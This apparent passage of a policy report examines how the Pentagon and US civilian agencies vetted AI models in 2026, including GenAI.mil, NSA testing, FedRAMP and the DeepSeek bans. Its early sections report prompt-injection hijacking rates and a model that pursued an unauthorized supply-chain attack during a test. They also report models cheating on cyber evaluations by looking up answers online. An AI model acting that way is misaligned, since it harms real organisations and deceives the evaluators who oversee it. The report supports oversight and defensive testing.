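A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, but in the figures that Schneier discussed, attackers hijacked it within 15 tries 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 5. A buyer who looked only at Zero Energy might think GPT-5.6 Sol the safest of the three OpenAI models. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted hijacking.

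Resistance to hijacking doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Attackers hijacked Anthropic's Mythos 5 within 15 tries only 2.6% of the time. Yet AISI found that, during one of its own tests, the model had pursued without permission a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or suppliers that others rely on). AI agents in that incident acted against real people and organizations. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection, and the Pentagon would need similarly isolated computers for capability tests.

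Models can also cheat. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and CAISI three times caught OpenAI's GPT-5 looking up answers to hacking puzzles online. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did before they trust a high score.

### Faults outside the model

Anthropic's testers failed to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a tightly restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Even with additional safeguards, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. A certificate that named only the model would cover both settings despite this difference in risk.

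The damage a successful attack can do depends on the model's permissions. Suppose two counties buy the same tested model for their benefits offices. One lets the chatbot read only the file a caseworker has open. The other connects it to the whole case database and lets it send email without approval. A letter that hijacks the chatbot might expose one family's records in the first county and could expose everyone's in the second.

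Some faults don't need an attacker. If the chatbot searches the database through an administrator's account, any caseworker can ask it about a neighbour's claim and get a correct answer. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem, because the model has done what it was asked. A tester has to log in as an ordinary caseworker, with fake records in the database, and check what the chatbot returns. Such mistakes are easy to make, as AISI's specialists found with their router.

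Good local settings can also limit the damage from model faults that testers missed. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible and having a person confirm risky actions, because nobody can guarantee that training data is clean. For example, an attacker can't use a backdoor in a chatbot to run commands if the chatbot has no ability to run them.

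## How the Pentagon vetted models for its own use, May to December 2026

While officials argued about who should test AI for everyone else, the Pentagon was vetting commercial models for its own workforce of more than three million people. That vetting is the best evidence of whether it could also have tested models for civilian agencies, states and cities. The evidence is patchy because the Pentagon announces which models it has approved but rarely describes how it examined them.

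### Agreements for classified networks

On 1 May, three days before Axios reported the testing plan, the Pentagon announced that seven companies had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks. They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX (whose AI business runs Grok), the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the NVIDIA-backed start-up Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours later. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the networks as impact level 6, which covers information up to Secret, and impact level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes level 7 as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

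Breaking Defense also reported that the companies' AI was now approved for these networks. The Pentagon was more cautious, writing that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products. A spokesperson said that some of them were still settling the details of their contracts. Officials gave no date for when anyone could use the models and mentioned no finished or planned security test. Because an agreement to supply a model does not authorize its operation, most of the vetting may not have happened yet.

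A later report probably confused GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, with the May agreements. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) relayed the report's claim that the portal already hosted products from seven of the eight companies at levels 6 and 7. But Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was still looking at taking the portal to higher classification levels.

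Emil Michael, the under secretary who had fallen out with Anthropic, told CNBC that relying on any one partner was irresponsible. He said the Pentagon had therefore recruited open-source developers, companies with proprietary models and infrastructure providers. This variety makes testing harder, because testers can study an open model much more closely than a closed one.

### The task force for the most secret systems

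In early May, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command (the military's command for operations in computer networks), emailed staff about a new task force from the two organizations. Politico revealed the task force on 20 May, citing three people familiar with the effort. The group would assess how to use Silicon Valley companies' models safely on highly classified Pentagon and NSA networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Cybersecitalia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive* reports that the task force had no direct connection to the executive order the White House was then drafting.

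Rudd sent his email in roughly the same week that Axios's sources described a plan for the Pentagon to test the models used by US governments. The Pentagon evidently still had questions about how to run such models safely on its own most sensitive systems, where deploying AI is much harder than in a city's parking office. It did have relevant expertise, as the NSA's AI Security Center was already working with the Commerce Department to analyse the hacking abilities of new models. But Politico's sources considered the task force highly sensitive and lacked permission to discuss it, so local officials were unlikely to see its findings.

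Cyber Command had also been building infrastructure that would let it swap one model for another, whoever made them. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026) that the swap had to work even if operators wanted an open-source model from China. If the surrounding system stays the same, testers need to examine its permissions and network connections only once. They would still have to test each new model inside that system, since CAISI had found that some Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones.

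### How ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. That day, a pop-up appeared on office computers with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". At least one senior Army official and the people in their office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hegseth then told everyone in the department in a memo to log in and start using GenAI.mil immediately.

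OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add a custom version of ChatGPT to the Pentagon's generative AI portal. In June, an OpenAI official expected the launch in early July. The Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on 31 August. It accredited the product for impact level 5, which Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes as the highest authorization for systems holding sensitive but unclassified data.

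Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the fullest account of the work in between, relying on a former defence official who had taken part in such tests. The official described the usual process and may not have worked on ChatGPT Mil. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, builds a separate environment for the model. Its staff find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and try to anticipate what people will ask it. Meanwhile, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get into the environment or the model could get out.

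This is mostly vulnerability testing, and it covers the whole system as well as the model. For example, a team that tracks what each user may see has a good chance of noticing a chatbot that uses an administrator's account to search. The process also fits what OpenAI had promised. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI described safeguards in both the model and the platform, and said that the Pentagon's data would stay in a government environment and would not train its commercial models.

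The Pentagon disclosed much less about the results. The Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil does not identify the underlying model, the attacks testers tried or how many succeeded. Officials also did not say whether the NSA would test again after OpenAI updated the model, although they promised to add features over time and each could give attackers a new way in. It's also unclear how much of the seven months was spent on testing, because DISA had to build the environment in the same period.

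Even less is known about Grok, which joined the portal on the same day with the same accreditation. The Pentagon had signed an agreement for Grok in December, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, and had hoped to deploy it in early 2026. The department's launch release calls the product "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use" but does not describe any testing. The listed features include "persistent projects" and reusable "playbooks", and a tester would want to know whether a hostile document saved in one of these could affect a colleague's work weeks later.

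When GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War told staff that its tools were certified for impact level 5, "making them secure for operational use". That overstates what an impact level can establish. In the same announcement, the Pentagon praised Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to reduce false answers. It may well do that, but it also exposes the model to prompt injections on web pages.

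### Whether other governments could have used the results

A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and involves routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon also told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat. Civilian agencies and states do much of the same paperwork, so NSA staff who had learned to hijack a contracting assistant on GenAI.mil would know a lot about hijacking one in a state purchasing office.

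But they would not have tested the product the state was buying. ChatGPT Mil is a custom version in its own environment, and a city that bought ordinary ChatGPT would get different safeguards and connect it to different records. The Pentagon could build one environment for three million people because they all work for the same department. Counties have no such shared system, so someone would still have to check each county's settings.

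Speed would also have been a problem, because if every government had needed to wait for the Pentagon, many would have got their models late or ignored the requirement. ChatGPT took almost seven months to reach the portal and Grok about eight. Stanley said at the end of June that an authorization to operate could take up to two years, by which time software and AI models might be out of date. The Pentagon was trying out AI agents to do some of the compliance paperwork, which could shorten the wait without reducing the time testers spend attacking a model.

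The same experts were also needed for other work. By late August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary pre-release program for new models, and *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency hoped for access to every model. Testing products for state and local governments would have added to this work and to the Pentagon's vetting of models for its own use.

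### From 80,000 users to two million

The portal grew quickly, according to Pentagon officials' figures. It passed a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, calls the June figure "daily users", but it fits much better with the Pentagon's running total of everyone who had used the portal. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, give later counts.

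| Date of report | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (launch) | 80,000 | Constantin |
| February 2026 | More than 1 million | Department of War |
| 1 May | More than 1.3 million | Department of War |
| 15 June | 1.5 million | Constantin |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| 31 August | More than 1.7 million | Department of War |
| 24 September | More than 2 million in one week | Graham |

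The total barely changed in July and August, then rose sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT and Grok became available. The new models may have attracted people who hadn't liked Gemini, though the figures don't show who used which model.

The best argument for testing centrally is that, at this scale, one careful examination can protect two million people, though any fault it misses can expose all of them.

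Users have also been building their own agents on the portal. Stanley counted more than 100,000 at the end of June, and in July an Air Force captain was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor how to make them. DISA and the NSA could not have examined these agents before admitting the underlying model, because the agents didn't exist yet. Unless the platform limits what an agent can read and do, a sailor with a day's training could build one that undoes some of the testers' work.

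### The Pentagon's written rules

Congress had asked for department-wide AI rules before the Pentagon plan became public. Section 1512 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems. The policy had to cover threats such as tampering, data leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Section 1533 required a cross-department team to develop a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Both sections cover the Pentagon's own AI and give the department no authority over what a civilian agency or a state buys.

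The Pentagon also has an AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which adapts its general security rules to AI. An instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, it allows Pentagon offices developing proprietary software to use only AI services that meet the guide's requirements and have passed the department's formal cybersecurity approval. The supplier must promise by contract not to share the government's data or prompts or use them to train outside models. It must also let designated officials audit how people use the service.

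Much of the instruction deals with code that models write. Developers must treat this code as unverified and give it much the same review and security tests as human-written code. If AI changes a part of a program that matters for security or safety, a human must approve the change. These checks might also catch harmful code from a backdoor that testers missed.

Teams must also record which models and versions they used, along with any significant datasets. If researchers later find a fault in one version, the Pentagon can trace the software that teams wrote with it. A state could copy this rule cheaply, without testing anything itself.

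Pentagon staff may not put the department's non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's systems and is approved for staff use. Admission to a portal like GenAI.mil is therefore valuable to a supplier, which gives the Pentagon leverage when it wants a fault fixed. A small town buying a few subscriptions has no comparable leverage.

### What the auditors found

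On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a study of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to making its AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included systems that recognize targets and process surveillance.

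Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, four said their project's requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, which could be a good sign, since teams that look for risks are more likely to find them.

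The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors selected the ten they examined, and some were at an early stage, so the results don't show that 40% of the Pentagon's AI ignores the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also stressed that the tenets are not binding rules.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the ten authorized posts in the Responsible AI Division were filled in February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four of the ten surveyed said that during the gap they had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

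All this bears only indirectly on security testing. The division's duties include testing and monitoring, but a former official interviewed by Nextgov credited DISA and the NSA with the security work on GenAI.mil, and the GAO's staffing figures don't cover those two agencies. A project could also follow every tenet and still be easy to hijack. The study is more useful as a sign of priorities. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", and his strategy that month defined responsible AI partly as using models without developers' restrictions on lawful military uses. A department that put so much weight on speed might have been reluctant to delay a city's chatbot or lend the city its testers.

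The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days was hardly long enough. More worryingly, its officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganized. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would act and got no response.

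### The October deadlines

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to produce two documents by 3 October, one on standard methods for testing AI and the other on baseline security practices. Neither appears to have become public by early December. Both may still have been finished on time, because publication had to wait for a White House review and the testing methods could stay partly classified.

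The delay matters less to the Pentagon than to everyone else, because Pentagon staff can read classified drafts. If the methods were published, a state could hire its own testers to apply them instead of waiting for the NSA to examine its chatbot. The same memorandum had already told several national security agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that their staff could get the newest models sooner, according to Government Executive (2026).

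## Testing for civilian agencies and states, June to December 2026

County clerks and most people who buy software for civilian federal agencies cannot read a classified Pentagon draft. For them, the White House's closest equivalent to the Pentagon testing plan was its voluntary pre-release program for developers' most capable closed models.

### What a buyer learns from the pre-release program

The White House completed the program by its 1 August deadline, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but announced no agreements and did not say when testing would start.

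Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in late August, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it for security tests. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, so the program may not have been running yet.

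Even once the testing is running, a government office that wants to buy a model will learn very little from it. Campus Technology notes that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing, or how one model compares with another.

The result would be somewhat useful to a buyer, because if text in a stranger's letter hijacks an agency's chatbot, a model that is good at hacking could do more damage from inside the network than a less skilled one. But the program doesn't measure how easily such a letter could hijack the model, which the buyer would want to know first.

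The program also leaves out open-weight models. A city might well choose one to keep residents' records on its own machines, and it would then have neither a government assessment nor a company's filters. CAISI or anyone else can test a downloadable model without asking its developer, which makes this gap easier to fill.

The program is voluntary, but Campus Technology argues that the government could make it nearly compulsory through its purchasing and research funding. In May, officials considered making participation a condition of federal contracts but dropped the idea, and the administration has not confirmed any such condition since. A buyer would gain little from the condition beyond knowing that the developer had taken part.

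According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), another weakness is that the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director alone decides which models pass the threshold. Developers can't check whether the agency treats them consistently, which gives them less reason to volunteer. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would run the tests and report to the NSA. The proposal compares this to FedRAMP's use of outside assessors. The first year would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million.

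These centres don't depend on the developers for money. But the Pentagon sponsors them, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA. Their reports would also be classified, so they wouldn't help the county clerk.

### The refusal to release the program's text

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for a public set of rules. They wanted to know which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones.

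Four days later a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, requested the program's records under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued to get them. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered the lawsuit in early September. The government soon produced 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from the nonprofit, was unimpressed. He gave his article *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) the subtitle "Very partly".

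On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the text of the program, the documents naming the "trusted partners" who get models early, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.

On 30 October, ONCD responded for itself and three other agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September, after the lawsuit.

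The administration gave its reasons in an index, the list of withheld records that an agency supplies in such a case. One entry is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Its date, 31 July, is consistent with the White House's claim that it finished on time. ONCD withheld the document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The third is hard to apply to a policy that officials have already adopted, but the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a page.

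Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because detailed hacking tests could help attackers improve their own systems. A list of trusted partners seems less likely to help them. But even a complete victory in court would help government buyers very little, because Protect Democracy's four categories do not include test results.

A draft executive order on AI security, also listed in the index, may matter more to the history of the Pentagon plan. It is dated 24 May, three days after the White House called off the signing ceremony. Bot Mutiny reports that the record includes discussion between ONCD and government lawyers about legal authorities. If a court releases the record, outsiders could see whether officials were still considering Pentagon tests at that point.

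### The halt to CAISI's publications

The White House told CAISI, a federal tester of AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. That left civilian buyers unable to read its new evaluations.

Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter dated 26 June, which his office released four days later under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help outside researchers as well as businesses. He also wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, but did not ask the White House to take any work away from the NSA.

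Publication resumed, at least in part, with the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models. The White House may have relaxed its instruction, or it may have objected mainly to publishing findings about American developers. It's also unclear whether Budd's letter made any difference.

Buyers therefore did not get quite what they needed, because few welfare offices were choosing between GLM and Kimi. An office choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini could learn something from the GLM-5.2 report, which used American models for comparison, but CAISI had not set out to rank those products for government buyers. The administration's AI Action Plan also gives CAISI the job of writing evaluation guidelines for federal agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Good guidelines might help more than another ranking, because an agency could apply them to its own chatbot.

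### What civilian agencies check instead

The binding directives that Trump told CISA to issue in June were meant to defend against attackers. Such a directive might make an agency patch its servers faster, but it would not show whether an applicant's letter could trick a benefits chatbot.

The officials in charge also did not want to write many rules. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished it. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, agreed and cited Gold Eagle as an example of cooperation with industry. Gold Eagle may find flaws in the software that agencies run, but it is not a test that a model has to pass.

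Meanwhile, federal agencies kept getting new models through FedRAMP. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and by August federal customers could use it through the company's FedRAMP-authorized enterprise service. Pentagon staff, whose version needed a separate environment, had waited almost seven months for ChatGPT. FedRAMP approves services rather than individual models, so an agency may get a new model within weeks, before any government tester has tried to hijack it.

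Grok was taking a slower route. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Agriculture Department is sponsoring Grok's developer, xAI, for FedRAMP High, the level for the most sensitive unclassified data. The health department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office already use Grok to varying degrees. In February, more than 30 civic groups complained to the White House budget office that Grok violated the administration's own purchasing requirements by failing on accuracy, neutrality and safety. A FedRAMP review can't settle that complaint because it mostly concerns hosting.

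GSA runs USAi.gov, a central site where agencies can try AI models. It would also be a sensible place for shared security tests. But Mondaq's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that GSA removed Anthropic from the site after Trump's February ban, which was unrelated to how well Claude resisted attacks. An agency that relies on a central service to compare models is also subject to decisions like this about which models the service includes.

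GSA did more for security with a new contract clause, issued on 28 September and effective from 19 October. The clause covers GSA purchases of language-model systems that will handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), suppliers must report security incidents and changes to the model, and handle the return and deletion of data. A company that resells someone else's model is still responsible for meeting these terms, so it must get the same promises from the developer.

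An agency that receives a change notice knows it should test again, but it still has to find somebody to do it. The clause also does not apply to commercial products in which the language model is only incidental, which may include a document editor with a button for summaries. A hostile instruction in a document could reach the model behind that button as easily as it could reach a chatbot.

On 14 October the acting federal chief information security officer, Michael Duffy, announced a working group on AI security governance within the council of agency security chiefs. He told a conference that the group would help them make faster decisions using AI and would develop a framework for governing AI systems. MeriTalk quotes Duffy as calling the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump had ordered the executive branch to use. Duffy spoke about governance in general and did not assign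 model testing to anyone. If agencies wanted to exchange test results, the council would be a good place to start, because its members are responsible for the agencies' computer security.

### Three orders against DeepSeek

In 2026, three US officials used a law on suppliers to ban the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products, including its AI models, from ordinary civilian systems. The ban did not depend on a test, unlike the approach Axios described in May.

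Agencies had previously dealt with DeepSeek one at a time. The Pentagon's computing agency, DISA, began blocking it on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Agriculture Department did so the same day, relying on risk ratings that Microsoft supplied with its security software. The Transportation Department followed two days later but at first had trouble blocking every web address that led to the service.

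The Agriculture Department had recorded only one attempt to reach DeepSeek by June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The article also quotes a former White House AI official who described a "very informal" central review that produced nothing significant. That month, members of Congress proposed a ban on DeepSeek, a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries, and a way to remove systems from the registry.

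The 2026 orders are based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law under which the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. An interagency council that includes the Pentagon investigates suppliers and sends recommendations to three officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that each may accept, change or reject the recommendation. The company has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit.

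Each official can issue an order without the others. The first order under the Act, issued by the Director of National Intelligence in September 2025, barred the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence systems. It did not bar Acronis from the Agriculture Department, though GSA removed the company's products from its main purchasing site.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the civilian order against DeepSeek on 24 July, according to most accounts, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates it to 26 June. The order took effect immediately but became public only on 19 October, the day before it appeared in the Federal Register as Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have.

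Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If the count began on 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, almost a month before publication. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the official notice does not explain how to count the days. CISA decides on the requests and can help agencies that lack the skills to remove the software. Homeland Security will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

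The order does not cover national security systems, even inside a civilian department. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders for systems under their authority. Those orders appear in a spreadsheet on the government's contracting site. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) found that neither of them gives reasons, and that the civilian order is broader because it includes other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Under these three orders alone, a vendor's tool built on a DeepSeek model could be illegal on the Agriculture Department's ordinary network but allowed on one of the Pentagon's.

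This division would also have complicated the Pentagon testing plan. If the Pentagon had tested a model for the Agriculture Department and found it dangerous, the Secretary of War could not have used the 2018 Act to remove it from the department's ordinary computers. He could have taken the finding to the council, but Homeland Security could have declined to act on it.

Homeland Security's published reasons are mostly about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, its accounts collect personal information, and Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' systems. A federal worker's prompts could therefore reach Chinese intelligence. This is a strong case against using DeepSeek's own app and website, but not against using a copy of the model that an American company runs in an American data centre, because those prompts need not go to China.

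Homeland Security justified banning such copies by saying the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. The research that Bot Mutiny describes in support of this found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the models. The department also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful output, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones is a better argument for banning the copies, because every copy of a model has the same weakness.

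Banning a supplier costs less than running a testing program and does not have to be repeated whenever the developer updates a model, but it is a crude measure. CyberScoop notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, although officials have also worried about Moonshot and Alibaba. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi would not violate the order, though it might violate its own rules.

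Contractors with the relevant clause in a civilian contract must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used anything made with DeepSeek. They must report anything they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). In February 2025, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) warned that a federal ban might reach ordinary commercial products and even very small purchases.

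### States and cities

The DeepSeek orders do not apply to state or local governments, except perhaps those that are federal contractors. A state university with a federal research contract, for example, might have to check the tools it uses for that work. Otherwise, each state decides for itself. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already restricted government personnel's use of DeepSeek. Texas had a similar ban.

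CISA's help with security tools under the June order could be valuable to a city with old software and few security staff. But a tool that finds flaws in the city's payroll system doesn't test the city's chatbot unless someone uses it on the chatbot and knows what to look for.

States have their own purchasing rules, which vary. Since 2022, Texas has required its agencies to use cloud services certified under its TX-RAMP program, which also recognizes FedRAMP approvals. California issued guidelines in 2024 directing departments to assess the risks of a generative AI tool before buying it. States already share cloud reviews through GovRAMP. If they shared the results of hijacking tests the same way, a dozen states buying the same model could share the cost of one good set of test attacks, though each would still have to check its own settings. A state could also copy GSA's clause on model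 changes, which takes little work to add to a contract.

The federal government cannot order states to test AI models. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not make state and local officers carry out a federal program. But Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5% of some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The conditions must be clear in advance, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money.

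The federal government could probably require states to test chatbots that process unemployment claims as a condition of the federal money that pays for processing those claims. It would have a much weaker legal case for attaching the same requirement to highway grants. Congress would normally have to authorize such a condition, because a president has little power to add new terms to money that Congress has already granted to the states.

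The federal government could also use access to its data to get states and local governments to test AI. The FBI makes local police departments follow its security policy to use its criminal-records databases, and the Internal Revenue Service sets rules for state agencies that receive federal tax data. Either agency could probably require a security test for any AI that handles its records. That might not need a new law, and it would cover some of the most sensitive information that states hold. It would not cover systems such as a city's parking chatbot, though testing those may matter less.

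### Who could still move the testing

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. A task force can coordinate agencies and recommend a tester, but announcing one does not change the law on civilian computer security. If Clayton's group wanted the Pentagon to test the Agriculture Department's chatbot, the simplest way would be to persuade the White House budget director, who sets security policy for such systems, to require the test.

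Extending the testing to states would require an act of Congress or a data-access rule like the FBI's. By the summer, lawmakers from both parties were interested in AI, and the Federation of American Scientists describes bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous systems. Such a law could give a federal agency great power over developers without requiring anyone to test the chatbots that states use.
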